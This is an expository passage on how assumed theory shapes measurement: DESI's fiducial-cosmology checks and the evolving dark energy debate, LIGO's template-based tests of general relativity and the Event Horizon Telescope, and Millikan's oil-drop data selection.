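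Astronomers can calculate the distance to an object of known length from how large it looks. At 3,000 megaparsecs, a length of 147 megaparsecs spans about 2.8 degrees of sky. The same length along the line of sight corresponds to a difference in redshift, which shows how fast the universe was expanding when the light was emitted. Both measurements depend on dark energy, because it affects the expansion.

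### Where the assumed model enters

*Validation of the DESI DR2 Measurements of Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (Andrade, Paillas and colleagues, 2025) lists three stages of the analysis that require an assumed model. The team used ΛCDM, with parameter values from the Planck satellite's 2018 results on the cosmic microwave background, the light left over from the early universe.

1. The team converts each redshift into a distance, which turns the catalogue into a three-dimensional map.
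2. It compares the pattern in the map with a template, a curve calculated from the assumed model.
3. It sharpens the pattern. Gravity has pulled galaxies towards one another and blurred it, so software estimates these movements and shifts the galaxies back. This requires the rate at which clumps of matter grow, which also comes from the assumed model, and an estimate of how much more strongly galaxies cluster than matter does.

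The standard model is thus involved in every distance that DESI reports. What keeps this from settling the result is that the team lets the template stretch or shrink until it matches the map. A rescaling parameter, α, records by how much. If D is the true distance to the galaxies and r the true length of the ruler, then

α = (D/r) / (D_assumed/r_assumed).

Suppose that the galaxies at some redshift are really 3,060 megaparsecs away, but the assumed model puts them at 3,000, about 2 per cent too near. If the model also underestimates depths by 2 per cent, every separation on the map is too small by the same proportion, and the pattern appears at about 144.1 megaparsecs instead of 147, where the template has it. The fit therefore gives α = 147/144.1 = 1.02, and multiplying the assumed distance by α gives the true distance, 3,060 megaparsecs. Assuming 3,060 from the start would have given α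 = 1 and the same distance.

A wrong assumption therefore shows up as a value of α different from 1, even in data processed with that assumption. The team let α vary from 0.8 to 1.2, a range wide enough to allow a contrary result. If the team had fixed α at 1, the analysis would have returned the assumed distances regardless of the observations, and a poor fit between map and template would have been the only sign of a mistake.

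The team uses two rescaling parameters: α_iso, which averages over the three dimensions, and α_AP, which compares depth with width. Sound travelled equally fast in all directions, so the pattern should be as deep as it is wide. If the assumed model stretches depth by the wrong amount, the pattern looks flattened or drawn out, and α_AP differs from 1.

A value of 1.02 could mean that the assumed distance was wrong, or that the distance was right and the ruler is 2 per cent shorter than assumed. DESI can help distinguish a wrong ruler from a mistake about dark energy because it measures α at redshifts from about 0.3 to 2.3. A wrong ruler changes α by the same factor at every redshift, while a mistake about dark energy changes it by different amounts. Measurements of the microwave background also fix the ruler's length to within about 0.2 per cent, if physicists are right about the early universe.

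### Changing the assumption

The example above is idealised. A real template might not match the true pattern at any amount of stretching, and the software might move galaxies to the wrong places. Pérez-Fernández, Medina-Varela and colleagues (2024), in *Fiducial-Cosmology-dependent systematics for the DESI 2024 BAO Analysis*, measured how much harm this does. They took 25 simulated surveys and analysed each one five times, once with the team's usual model and once with each of four others, changing the model at all three stages. After allowing for the expected change in α, they looked for any shift that remained. These are the shifts in α_iso for one sample, luminous red galaxies at redshifts between 0.8 and 1.1, in one of their two ways of analysing the pattern:

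| Assumed model | Largest change in assumed distances at any redshift | Remaining shift in α_iso |
|---|---|---|
| Less matter | 4.4% longer | 0.01 ± 0.01% |
| Dark energy that changes | 6.9% shorter | −0.10 ± 0.03% |
| More fast, light particles in the early universe | 1.9% longer | 0.12 ± 0.01% |
| Weaker clustering of matter | none | 0.02 ± 0.01% |

A mistake of several per cent in the assumed distances thus left an error of about 0.1 per cent, compared with a statistical uncertainty of 0.84 per cent for this sample. For the first data release, the team allowed an error of 0.1 per cent in both rescaling parameters to account for the choice of model.

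The third model in the table deserves more suspicion than the others because its extra particles, such as neutrinos, would have displaced the sound pattern in a way that stretching the template cannot imitate. The resulting shift was about 0.2 per cent across the samples. Pérez-Fernández and colleagues left it out of the allowance, arguing that it concerns how one interprets the ruler and that Planck's data already make so many extra particles unlikely. This is defensible, since the evidence from Planck does not depend on DESI's template, but it means the 0.1 per cent allowance covers only models reasonably close to the standard one.

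Small errors mattered more in the second release, which improved the combined precision of the distances from 0.52 to 0.24 per cent. Andrade and colleagues repeated the analysis of the real data under the same four models, and the distances changed by no more than half their statistical uncertainty. When they then assumed the evolving dark energy model that best fitted DESI's data together with other measurements, the average distances changed by at most 0.2 of the uncertainty, and the ratio of depth to width by at most 0.4. They had already raised the allowance for α_AP from 0.1 to 0.18 per cent for some samples because of a similar trial on simulated galaxies, while the true results were still hidden from them.

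Gsponer, Ramirez-Solano and colleagues (2025), in *Fiducial-Cosmology-dependent systematics for the DESI 2024 Full-Shape Analysis*, ran the same kind of check on an analysis that uses the whole pattern of clustering, not only the ruler. There too, changing the assumed model moved the results by less than half of the statistical uncertainty.

All 25 simulations in the trials started from the standard model, so they show that assuming a wrong model does little harm if the standard model is true. They don't show whether assuming the standard model might hide the fact that it is false. The reruns on real data are more relevant to that worry, because those data were not simulated from an assumed model, and the reruns give nearly the same distances whichever model the analysts assume. Some earlier studies also simulated universes that differed from the standard model, and according to Pérez-Fernández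 and colleagues, most of those studies found the method reliable, but with some error for extreme models.

Other assumptions stayed the same in all these reruns. The team calculated the length of the ruler from standard physics of the early universe. To infer how dark energy behaves from the distances, it assumed that general relativity governs the expansion and that dark matter thins out in step with the growing volume of space. For most of its results, it also assumed that space is flat. An error in any of these assumptions could make dark energy seem to change when it is constant, or the other way round.

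The ruler is the most obvious candidate. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, report that DESI's distances out to a redshift of about 1 are about 2 per cent shorter than ΛCDM predicts with parameter values from Planck. This corresponds to an α of about 0.98 and is about twenty times the 0.1 per cent allowed for the choice of model. If the ruler were 2 per cent longer, the distances would be too, and the case for changing dark energy would weaken. Theorists have proposed changes to the early universe that alter the ruler, but they did so to resolve a disagreement about the present rate of expansion, and doing so requires a shorter ruler.

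### The evidence against constant dark energy

*DESI DR2 Results II* (DESI Collaboration, 2025) reports that ΛCDM describes DESI's distances well on their own. A conflict with the model appears when cosmologists combine these distances with other measurements. The galaxy map, the microwave background and exploding stars each fit ΛCDM, but each fit requires a different amount of matter in the universe. Similarly, the two gas bulbs in the example gave two temperatures for the same bath.

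To test whether dark energy changes, the collaboration used a simple formula for w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density:

w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. Constant dark energy has w₀ = −1 and w_a = 0. When w is above −1, the density falls as the universe expands, and when w is below −1, it rises. One combination of data gave w₀ = −0.75 and w_a = −0.86. With these values, the density of dark energy rose until about four billion years ago, reached a peak some 13 per cent above its present value, and has been falling since.

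Physicists state the strength of such a result in standard deviations, or σ. If dark energy is constant, chance alone should produce a preference for change of 2.8σ about once in 200 trials, and one of 4.2σ about once in 37,000. DESI's distances and the microwave background together preferred changing dark energy at 3.1σ. Adding supernovae moved the figure up or down, depending on the sample. The supernovae in question, called type Ia, are exploding stars that all reach nearly the same brightness after some corrections, so their apparent brightness shows how far away they are. The three samples gave these results, two of which later changed when astronomers revised the samples:

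| Supernova sample | Preference in 2025 | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.8σ | – |
| Union3 | 3.8σ | 3.4σ |
| Dark Energy Survey, five years | 4.2σ | 3.2σ |

The drop from 4.2σ to 3.2σ came mainly from a recalibration called Dovekie. Supernovae are rare, so astronomers have to combine observations from several telescopes, which differ in how they respond to light of different colours. A small error in putting these observations on a common scale can make nearby supernovae look too bright or too faint compared with distant ones. Lahav and Shah explain that the revisions also improved the treatment of the galaxies in which the stars exploded. Neither change involved the model that DESI's team assumed when it made the map.

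Even 3.2σ is weaker evidence than it sounds. Lahav and Shah cite a calculation by the Dovekie team that it amounts to odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of changing dark energy. If dark energy were constant, data that fit it this badly would occur by chance only about once in 730 trials. The odds are much lower than that figure might suggest because the formula for w has two adjustable numbers, whose values nobody had predicted. With the best values, the data are about 730 times as probable as they are with constant dark energy. But most of the values that the formula allows fit the data badly, and the likelihood ratio averaged over all of them is only about 5, enough to raise a probability of 50 per cent to 83.

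The average depends on which values the analyst considered possible beforehand, so analysts can reasonably differ. Lahav and Shah think the odds are robust to any sensible choice. But García-García, Ferreira and Wolf (2026), in *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy*, cite a broad comparison of data sets and prior assumptions that found no evidence for change.

### The dispute at the end of 2026

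Cosmologists have not settled the question. In *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (June 2026), Li, Du and colleagues called the evidence "far from conclusive" because its strength varies with the supernova sample, the calibration and the combination of datasets. The formula for w seems to matter less. In *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO* (2026), Wang, Wang and Zhang tried five formulas with three supernova samples, one of them recalibrated, and found that the data favored a changing w at between 2.1σ and 3.7σ.

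In September, Lahav and Shah judged the case for changing dark energy "Not Proven", borrowing the old Scottish verdict. They count simplicity in favour of constant dark energy. Fitting a single unchanging w to the data gives about −0.97, and it would be odd for a changing w to average so close to −1. The best fit also requires w to have been below −1 in the past, which is impossible in the simplest theories of changing dark energy.

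The three kinds of data are still hard to reconcile under ΛCDM, and so are the masses of neutrinos. Laboratory experiments show that the three types of neutrino have a combined mass of at least about 0.058 electronvolts. The latest cosmological data put it below 0.048 under ΛCDM, but below 0.129 if dark energy changes over time. The conflict with the laboratory result is some evidence against ΛCDM, since that result does not depend on galaxies or supernovae. But the cosmological limit comes partly from the same DESI distances, so an error in those could produce both problems.

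News since then has mostly favoured the idea that dark energy is changing. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reports on a new catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae that also suggests this. In November, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) described the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey, which do not quite fit the standard model either. The same month, *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quoted the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Lahav and Shah's caution still seems wiser. They point out that several disagreements of 2σ to 3σ in cosmology have faded after astronomers revised the data, and that physicists usually wait for 5σ before they announce a discovery.

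The two sides disagree about calibration, possible errors in each kind of data and how to turn a fit into odds. Every distance on DESI's map was calculated by assuming ΛCDM, but this circularity is not the main issue. If the assumption had biased the distances towards ΛCDM, it would have hidden the discrepancy, and the reruns show that any such bias is far too small to matter. ΛCDM can still avoid refutation in the way Duhem described, if the mistake lies in an auxiliary assumption. Lahav and Shah think that defending it requires an undiscovered error in one of the three datasets (supernovae, the microwave background or galaxy distances) and a statistical fluke in the other two.

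Astronomers can look for such errors. The Vera Rubin Observatory and its partner surveys should collect about a hundred times as many supernovae as all earlier observations combined. Lahav and Shah expect the first few years of these data to bring the evidence to 5σ, if the preferred values of w₀ and w_a don't change and calibration keeps improving.

Another possible error is in the estimate of how much of the microwave background's light scattered off gas on its way to Earth. Cosmologists need this quantity, called τ, to work out the amount of matter in the universe. Planck's data give values between about 0.05 and 0.06, but an estimate that leaves out Planck's large-scale measurements gives 0.078 ± 0.013. If τ is above 0.07, the data no longer favour dark energy that changes over time. The Japanese-led LiteBIRD satellite, due for launch in 2032, should measure τ three times as precisely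 as Planck did.

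## Black holes: testing relativity when only relativity can read the signal

When two black holes merged more than a billion years ago, the only signal physicists receive from them is one gravitational wave, a ripple in space that passes the Earth in a fraction of a second. They have no other source to compare it with, whereas cosmologists who doubt DESI's distances can compare them with supernovae. Physicists need general relativity to work out the black holes' masses from the wave, and they use the same wave to test general relativity.

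The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two detectors, one in Washington State and one in Louisiana. Each is an interferometer like Michelson and Morley's, but with arms 4 kilometres long. A passing gravitational wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other by about 10⁻¹⁸ metres, less than a thousandth of the width of a proton. Two similar detectors, Virgo in Italy and KAGRA in Japan, belong to the same network, and the teams publish together.

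### Finding a signal in the noise

The noise in the detectors is usually stronger than the wave. To find a wave, physicists compare the data with a template, the signal they would expect from a particular pair of black holes. Suppose each of 400 successive readings contains noise of typical size 1 and a signal of size 0.5, and the template gives the signal's expected sign, +1 or −1, for each reading. The physicists multiply each reading by the template's sign and add the results. The signal contributes 400 × 0.5 = 200. The noise has random signs, so it mostly cancels and contributes about √400 = 20. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about 10, although the signal doesn't stand out in any single reading.

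This technique, matched filtering, works only if the template is nearly right. If a quarter of the signs are wrong, the signal contributes 0.5 × (300 − 100) = 100, and the ratio drops to 5. LIGO's templates come from general relativity. Nobody has an exact solution for two merging black holes, so physicists solve the equations on computers and use the results to calibrate faster formulas.

A false theory could therefore make physicists miss gravitational waves, but it could hardly make them detect waves that are not there. They judge a candidate signal by estimating how often noise alone would match some template equally well, and that rate does not depend on whether relativity is true.

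Searches without templates provide an independent check. Doboszewski and Elder (2025), in *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?*, point out that such searches also found LIGO's first wave, on 14 September 2015. They look for a burst of extra power that reaches at least two detectors together. Disturbances in the detectors produce false detections more easily in these searches than in template searches, but these searches don't depend on templates, so each kind makes the other more credible.

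The check does not cover every signal. *GWTC-5.0* (2026), the network's latest catalogue, brings the total to 390 probable signals up to January 2025. For the newest ones, the teams ran three template searches and one search that assumes little about the signal's shape. All four found GW240621_195059, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 or 28. But only the template searches found GW240629_145256, with a ratio of about 12.6. According to one of them, noise would imitate such a signal once in 40,000 years.

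### From the wave to the black holes

The next step is to infer what produced the wave. Physicists calculate waves for many combinations of masses, spins, distances and orientations, and find out which combinations fit the data. The easiest part to follow is the inspiral, in which the black holes lose energy and circle each other faster and faster. To a first approximation, the frequency f of the wave rises at the rate

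df/dt = (96/5) π^(8/3) (GM/c³)^(5/3) f^(11/3).

Here M is the "chirp mass", (m₁m₂)^(3/5)/(m₁ + m₂)^(1/5), where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses. Anyone who measures the frequency and how fast it rises can calculate M. The loudest signal so far, GW250114, had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 77 and a chirp mass of 31.2 suns, which is about 9 per cent larger than the true value because of the expansion of the universe. By the formula, its frequency was rising by about 47 hertz per second as it passed 30 hertz.

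Suppose that black holes lose energy 10 per cent faster than relativity predicts. The frequency would also rise 10 per cent faster. Physicists who used the formula would get a chirp mass of 33.0 suns instead of 31.2, which is too large by a factor of 1.1^(3/5), and they could not detect the mistake from the formula alone. The calculated mass would hide the discrepancy, as the length of the arms did in the interferometer without a wooden rod.

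Doboszewski and Elder call a measurement inferentially circular when it depends on the assumption it is used to support and that assumption plays a "constitutive" role in the measurement. The second condition excludes harmless cases where the experimenters could still have obtained a result against the assumption. They add that dependence on theory may also do harm if no independent check could reveal a bias. They consider LIGO's inference of masses and spins the most severe case they examined, because it relies on relativity throughout and nothing else gives access to the source.

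### Five ways to reduce the dependence

Doboszewski and Elder describe five strategies for scientists in this position:

- Independent evidence: measure the same thing by a route that does not use the theory.
- Weakening: repeat the measurement under other assumptions, and widen the stated uncertainty to cover the different results.
- Explicit comparison: calculate what a particular rival theory predicts and compare that with the data.
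- Generic effects: look for something that many rivals would produce and the theory does not.
- Parameterization: add numbers to the theory's formulas that are zero if the theory is right, and measure them.

Astronomers have no independent evidence about a given pair of merging black holes, because no one has detected light from such a merger, although some neutron star mergers have produced detectable light. Evidence from other systems can still support relativity. Radio timing of two pulsars that orbit each other limits some departures from the theory more tightly than any gravitational wave does. But the pulsars move much more slowly than merging black holes, and gravitational waves give tighter limits on effects that grow with speed.

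Weakening a result by widening its error bars fails for a different reason. A result with wider error bars is compatible with more theories, so it depends less on the one that the physicists assumed. Sophie Ritson and Kent Staley described this strategy in 2021, using two measurements from the Large Hadron Collider. DESI's team did something similar when it allowed an error of 0.1 per cent for its choice of model. Doboszewski and Elder argue that weakening would make LIGO's results uninformative, because physicists want the inferred masses and spins to respond to small differences in the signal and the model.

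In the example above, allowing for 10 per cent more energy loss would add 6 per cent to the uncertainty of a chirp mass that physicists now know to about 1.5 per cent. The result would still be precise enough for many purposes in astronomy. The bigger problem is that nobody knows how large a departure from relativity to allow for.

LIGO can use the other three strategies. Explicit comparison is the hardest, because theorists have worked out full signals for very few rival theories, and it cannot cover rivals that nobody has thought of. Generic effects are easier to look for. If the merged object had a surface instead of a horizon, part of the wave might bounce off it and arrive late as an echo. *GWTC-4.0: Tests of General Relativity. III* (2026) describes four kinds of search for echoes, none of which found good evidence of one. The teams have since stopped looking, because they did not expect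 to improve the limits much.

Another generic effect is the pattern in which a wave stretches space. Relativity allows two patterns, and some rival theories allow others. Since the detectors lie at different angles, their relative responses show which patterns are present, whatever the wave's exact shape. The data count against a purely "vector" wave by more than two million to one. They slightly favour a mixture of vector patterns and the usual two, by about 8 to 1. The teams call this preference inconclusive, since irregular noise can favour the more flexible hypothesis.

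### What remains after subtraction

About fifteen numbers describe a pair of black holes and its position relative to the Earth. A loud signal contains much more information than physicists need to determine these numbers, so adjusting them cannot remove every discrepancy between relativity's predictions and the signal. The signal can therefore test relativity, just as a second gas bulb in the same bath could show that a law of expansion was wrong.

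The simplest test is to subtract the best-fitting template from the data. If relativity describes the wave, only noise should remain. The analysts search the remainder for any pattern that the detectors share, using short wave packets that do not come from relativity. They set an upper limit on the strength of such a pattern, then repeat the procedure on 200 nearby stretches of data without a known signal. The p-value is the fraction of those stretches that give a limit at least as high.

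*Black Hole Spectroscopy and Tests of General Relativity with GW250114* (2025) gives an upper limit of 6.86 on the signal-to-noise ratio left after subtracting the template from the signal. Noise alone would give a ratio at least that high about one time in three (p = 0.34). The whole signal had a ratio of 77, so the template must match the wave to at least 77/√(77² + 6.86²), or 99.6 per cent.

*GWTC-5.0: Tests of General Relativity* (2026) applies the test to 72 newer signals, among them GW250114. The lowest p-value was 0.03, which occurred twice, as one should expect with 72 signals (72 × 0.03 is about 2). But most of these signals were much fainter, and the test shows only that the match is at least 87 per cent on average. A template with the wrong masses might also fit a wave that relativity does not describe, leaving little after subtraction.

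### The early and late parts of the signal

A second test can catch some of these mistakes. After the merger, the new black hole settles down by giving off a fading tone, like a struck bell. The analysts split the signal at a frequency near the end of the inspiral and calculate the final black hole's mass and spin separately from the lower and higher frequencies. Both calculations use relativity, but in different ways, so an error in the theory need not change both results by the same amount.

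In GW250114, the early part of the signal gave a final mass 2 per cent higher than the late part did, with a 90 per cent range from 4 per cent lower to 9 per cent higher. The two spin values differed by 1 per cent, plus or minus 11 per cent. *GWTC-4.0: Tests of General Relativity. I* (2026) reports agreement of about the same precision for many earlier signals combined.

The test is real but not very sensitive. In the example with 10 per cent more energy loss, the early part of the signal would give a mass about 6 per cent too high. If the late part behaved as relativity predicts, the two mass estimates would differ by about 6 per cent, which is within the range for GW250114.

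The physicists also used the separate parts of the signal to test a theorem Stephen Hawking derived from relativity, that the total area of black hole horizons cannot shrink. The masses and spins imply that the area grew from roughly 240,000 to 380,000 square kilometres, an increase 4.8 standard deviations from zero. Relativity supplies the formula for the area, but the late part of the signal could still have implied a black hole too small to satisfy the theorem.

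The newest catalogue no longer includes the comparison of a signal's early and late parts. Narayan and colleagues had shown that the two parts of some ordinary signals can appear to disagree even if relativity is true. A disagreement would therefore have been weaker evidence against relativity than it seemed.

### Parameters that should be zero

Yunes and Pretorius (2009), in *Fundamental Theoretical Bias in Gravitational Wave Astrophysics and the Parameterized Post-Einsteinian Framework*, proposed adding adjustable departures from relativity to the templates. During the inspiral, relativity gives the phase of the wave, which records how many cycles have passed, as a series in the speed v of the black holes. Leaving out some details, the series is proportional to

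(c/v)⁵ × [ψ₀ + ψ₂(v/c)² + ψ₃(v/c)³ + …].

The masses and spins determine every ψ. The analysts replace one of them, say ψ₃, with ψ₃(1 + δ₃) and let the data choose δ₃ along with the masses and spins. Relativity requires δ₃ = 0. They do the same for the pitch of the final tone and for its damping time, which measures how slowly the tone fades. These are 90 per cent ranges for the departures, as fractions of the predicted values:

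| Quantity | GW250114 | Many signals combined |
|---|---|---|
| First inspiral term, ψ₀ | −0.03 to 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.09 |
| Inspiral term ψ₃ | −0.03 to 0.02 | −0.07 to 0.07 |
| Frequency of the final tone | 0.00 to 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.02 |
| Damping time of the final tone | −0.10 to 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.13 |

The combined values for the inspiral come from the previous catalogue, and those for the final tone come from the newest. An energy loss 10 per cent above the prediction would correspond to a departure of about −0.09 in ψ₀, well outside the range for GW250114, so this test can exclude an error that comparing the early and late parts would not detect. For the final tone, the rest of the signal implied a frequency of 247.6 hertz and a damping time of 4.13 milliseconds. The analysis that let both vary gave 251.5 hertz and 4.06 milliseconds.

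The ranges need some care because analysts usually vary one term at a time, whereas a real rival theory would probably change several terms and the merger as well. *GWTC-5.0* cites simulations in which the method gave limits much smaller than the true departure from relativity.

### What happened when results disagreed

The range in the last row of the table does not include zero. When the teams multiply the results of all suitable signals together, the final tone appears to last about 7 per cent longer than relativity predicts. When frequency and damping time are considered together, relativity's prediction lies on the edge of the 98.1 per cent region. Chance alone would put it at least that far out about once in 50 times. That figure was 93.8 per cent two catalogues ago and 98.6 per cent in the previous one.

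The teams suggest several causes, including irregular noise, imperfect templates, the small number of signals and selection. They analyse only signals with a strong enough late part, and a tone that lasts longer is stronger, so signals in which noise happens to prolong the tone are more likely to be included. In the five loudest signals the departure shrinks to 2 per cent, give or take 8. That is reassuring, but it depends heavily on GW250114. The other four give 8 per cent, with a range that includes zero.

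*How general relativity stacks up* (2026) combines 28 loud signals to look for a shared departure from general relativity, and finds a similarly weak hint. The data were about 1.6 times as probable with such a departure as without one, which is hardly evidence.

Results from some individual signals disagreed with relativity more clearly, and the teams blamed auxiliary assumptions. One analysis of GW241011_233834 gave biased results because its templates leave out the wobbling of the black holes' orbit. To check this, the analysts simulated a wave that obeys relativity and has the same wobble, and the same analysis produced a similar bias. Results from templates that include the wobble agreed with relativity. For GW241127_061008, one analysis gave two possible answers, one in conflict with relativity. The conflicting answer disappeared when the analysts left out data from the Louisiana detector,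 which had recorded a disturbance at the time.

GW240621_195059 is a less satisfactory case. The inspiral analysis gave no clear answer, and the teams left the signal out of that combined result because they suspected small disturbances in the noise, although they had seen no obvious problem with the data. In a separate analysis of the final tone, relativity's prediction fell outside the 90 per cent range for one choice of starting time, because a fainter second tone seemed higher in pitch than predicted. The teams then added a simulated relativistic wave to ten samples of artificial noise. In one sample, the prediction also fell outside the range, but because the pitch was too low. None of the samples reproduced the high pitch in the real data. The teams concluded that the signal was unsuitable for this test.

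Each decision is reasonable, but the policy is lopsided because the teams looked more closely at results that put relativity outside the 90 per cent range. Errors that produce agreement therefore get less scrutiny, which makes agreement somewhat more likely even if relativity is false. Agreement is still not certain, because the explanations for the other two signals passed checks they could have failed, and the teams published the disagreements along with their reasons.

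### Signals that fit no template

Yunes and Pretorius called the assumption that relativity is correct throughout, from when a gravitational wave forms to when it arrives, "fundamental bias". If that assumption is wrong, physicists may misread some signals and miss others, and so misjudge how many black holes there are and how heavy they tend to be. Cornish, Sampson and colleagues (2011), in *Gravitational Wave Tests of General Relativity with the Parameterized Post-Einsteinian Framework*, also describe the dangers of misreading and missing signals.

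Misreading is hardest to notice in faint signals. If the best relativistic template matches a wave to 97 per cent but has the wrong masses, the part it misses has a signal-to-noise ratio √(1 − 0.97²), or 0.24, times that of the whole signal. For a signal with a ratio of 12, this is 2.9, which the noise would hide. For one as loud as GW250114, it is nearly 19, far above the limit of 6.86. Yunes, Siemens and Yagi (2024), in *Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Ground-Based Detectors and Pulsar-Timing Arrays*, call hidden misreading "stealth bias" and cite calculations in which it shifts a source's inferred properties by more than the statistical uncertainty without any visible anomaly.

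Missed signals are a harder problem, because no test can use a wave that nobody has found. The tests in the newest catalogue also require a signal that noise would mimic less than once in a thousand years, and signals that resemble a template meet this standard more easily. Searches without templates would probably catch a short, loud wave of unfamiliar shape, but a long, faint one could still go undetected. So far, every highly significant candidate has looked like a merger of black holes or neutron stars.

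How much this matters depends on how relativity might fail. If gravity departs slightly from the theory everywhere, that should show up in the loud signals that physicists do find. If only some unknown kind of object behaves differently, LIGO's data may agree with relativity partly because LIGO has never recorded a signal from such an object.

### The Event Horizon Telescope

The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to observe much larger black holes, and it needs relativity at a different stage. Its best-known target is the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87. Each pair of telescopes measures one component of the pattern of radio brightness on the sky, and software reconstructs an image from these components. In 2019 three reconstruction methods all produced a thin ring, brighter on one side, around a dark centre. The methods assume little about the source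 and do not use simulations of black holes. They could have produced an image without a dark centre, which would have counted against the usual account of the object.

Earlier data, from 2009 to 2013, came from only three to five telescopes, too few for an image, so Wielgus and colleagues fitted simple shapes to them. A plain blob without a dark centre fitted each year's data, but its size and orientation changed greatly from year to year. Rings fitted too, and their size stayed nearly the same. The team had assumed a ring because of the 2017 observations behind the famous image, but the yearly fits could still have given different sizes.

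Estimating the black hole's mass requires much more relativity. The ring is about 42 microarcseconds across. To convert this to a mass, the team uses simulations of hot gas moving in the curved space that relativity predicts. In these simulations, the ring is about 11 times as wide as the black hole's gravitational radius, GM/c². That radius therefore spans 3.8 microarcseconds, which at M87's distance corresponds to a mass of about 6.5 billion suns. The team estimated the radius in three ways and got the same value, but all three relied on the same library of simulations, so their agreement doesn't rule out an error in the library.

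Unlike LIGO's physicists, astronomers can measure the mass of this black hole by other means. The motions of stars near the centre of M87 had suggested a mass of about 6.2 billion suns, and the motions of gas about 3.5 billion. The telescope's value agrees with the estimate from stars but not with the one from gas. Astronomers know the mass of the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy more securely, from stars they have watched orbit it. That mass implies a dark region roughly 50 microarcseconds across, and the ring in the image the team published in 2022 measures about 52.

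## Oil drops and particle colliders: when theory decides which data are kept

Physicists who search for gravitational waves may miss signals that resemble none of their templates. Robert Millikan, by contrast, left out data deliberately. When he measured the charge of the electron in Chicago before the First World War, he often calculated the result for an oil drop before deciding whether to publish it.

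### The charge on an oil drop

Millikan wanted to show that electric charge comes in equal units. Many physicists already believed this, but earlier experimenters had mostly measured the average charge of many particles, and individual charges can vary widely around an average. In *The Isolation of an Ion, a Precision Measurement of Its Charge*, Millikan (1910) reported that he could watch a single drop for as long as he liked while it carried anything from 1 to 150 units.

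He and his student Harvey Fletcher sprayed oil between two metal plates and timed one drop at a time through a small telescope. With the voltage off, a drop falls at a steady speed v₁, at which the resistance of the air balances its weight. With the voltage on, a charged drop can rise at a steady speed v₂. The resistance is proportional to the speed, so the weight equals kv₁ and the electric force equals k(v₁ + v₂), where k depends on the size of the drop and the viscosity of the air. The electric force is also the charge q times the field strength E, which gives

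q = k(v₁ + v₂)/E.

Now and then a drop gains or loses charge, which suddenly changes its rising speed but not its falling speed. Since k and E stay constant, v₁ + v₂ is proportional to the charge. Suppose a drop falls at 0.40 millimetres per second and rises first at 0.20, then at 0.50, 0.80 and 1.10. The sums are 0.60, 0.90, 1.20 and 1.50, or 2, 3, 4 and 5 times 0.30. Millikan found whole-number ratios like these in drop after drop.

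Millikan expected charge to have a smallest unit and described his results in terms of it. But this did not guarantee the outcome, as the philosopher James Woodward argues in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. The calculated charges might have been 0.60, 0.83, 1.19 and 1.50, which have no common unit of any plausible size. The test gets weaker as the charge grows. If the measurements can be wrong by 1 per cent, a charge of 50 units is uncertain by half a unit either way, so every possible reading agrees with some whole number, and the real evidence came from the drops with only a few units.

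To find the size of the unit, e, Millikan also needed k, which depended on the drop's radius. He calculated the radius from the drop's falling speed and the density of oil. The smallest drops slip between the molecules of the air and fall faster than Stokes's law, the usual formula, predicts. Without a correction, smaller drops gave larger values of e. Millikan worked out the correction by plotting the drops' results on a graph. If all drops share one unit, the results should form a straight line, but they might not have done so. Millikan (1925), in *The nature of the evidence for the divisibility of the electron*, insisted that he had not presupposed the unit even here, and that the ratios between successive charges on each drop proved its existence directly.

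### The drops that Millikan left out

In 1913 Millikan published a value of e based on 58 drops. He wrote that he had not selected them and that they were all the drops he had studied on 60 consecutive days. His notebooks show that this was untrue. By Allan Franklin's count, Millikan studied 107 drops between 13 February 1912, when he observed the first drop he published, and 16 April, and he left out 49 of them.

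The SHiPS Resource Center's *Flirting with Fraud* lists remarks that Millikan wrote beside his data, including "Publish this Beautiful one", "Error high will not use" and "Too high by 1%". These remarks suggest why he left out some of the data. The most troubling case is the second drop of 16 April. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan was satisfied that the apparatus was working and wrote "Publish" next to the data. Then he calculated e, found that it disagreed with his other values, and wrote "Won't work". He never published the drop or any reason for leaving it out.

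Many of the other omissions look more innocent. Millikan never calculated a charge for nearly half of the 49 drops, so he cannot have rejected those for giving the wrong one. Franklin recalculated e with the omitted drops included and found that its value hardly changed, though its statistical uncertainty grew a little. An incorrect figure for the viscosity of air had a much larger effect, making Millikan's e about 0.6 per cent too low.

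Such selection can do more harm when the experimenter expects the wrong value. Suppose readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, and he expects a value 1 per cent too low. If he keeps only the readings within 1 per cent of what he expects, he keeps just under half of them. Their average is only about 0.3 per cent above his expectation, and they scatter half as much as the full set, so he will report a wrong value with too much confidence. Selection could therefore have distorted the size of Millikan's unit, but it could hardly have created the unit, because the whole-number ratios appeared within single drops.

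### Ehrenhaft's smaller charges

Felix Ehrenhaft, a physicist in Vienna, thought there was no elementary unit of charge. From 1910 he reported charges well below Millikan's e on tiny particles of metal, and later charges many times smaller still. He also recalculated Millikan's early results reading by reading and got charges scattered over a wide range. If Ehrenhaft was right, Millikan was discarding evidence against his own theory.

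But the charges Ehrenhaft calculated depended on the density of his particles, which he had to assume. If a speck of silver is really a loose clump with a quarter of the density of solid silver, its true radius and charge are both twice the calculated values. A speck carrying one electron would then appear to carry half an electron's charge. The ratios between successive charges on one particle do not depend on its density, which is why Millikan relied on them so heavily.

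No single experiment settled the dispute. Other physicists found that the smaller charges appeared mainly on the smallest particles, for which the assumptions about shape, density and air resistance were least reliable. Rutherford and Geiger had measured e in 1908 by counting alpha particles and dividing their total charge by their number, and Planck had calculated it from the radiation of hot bodies. Both values were within 3 per cent of Millikan's, and neither method depended on how small particles fall through air. By the mid-1920s most physicists had sided with Millikan, though Ehrenhaft never conceded.

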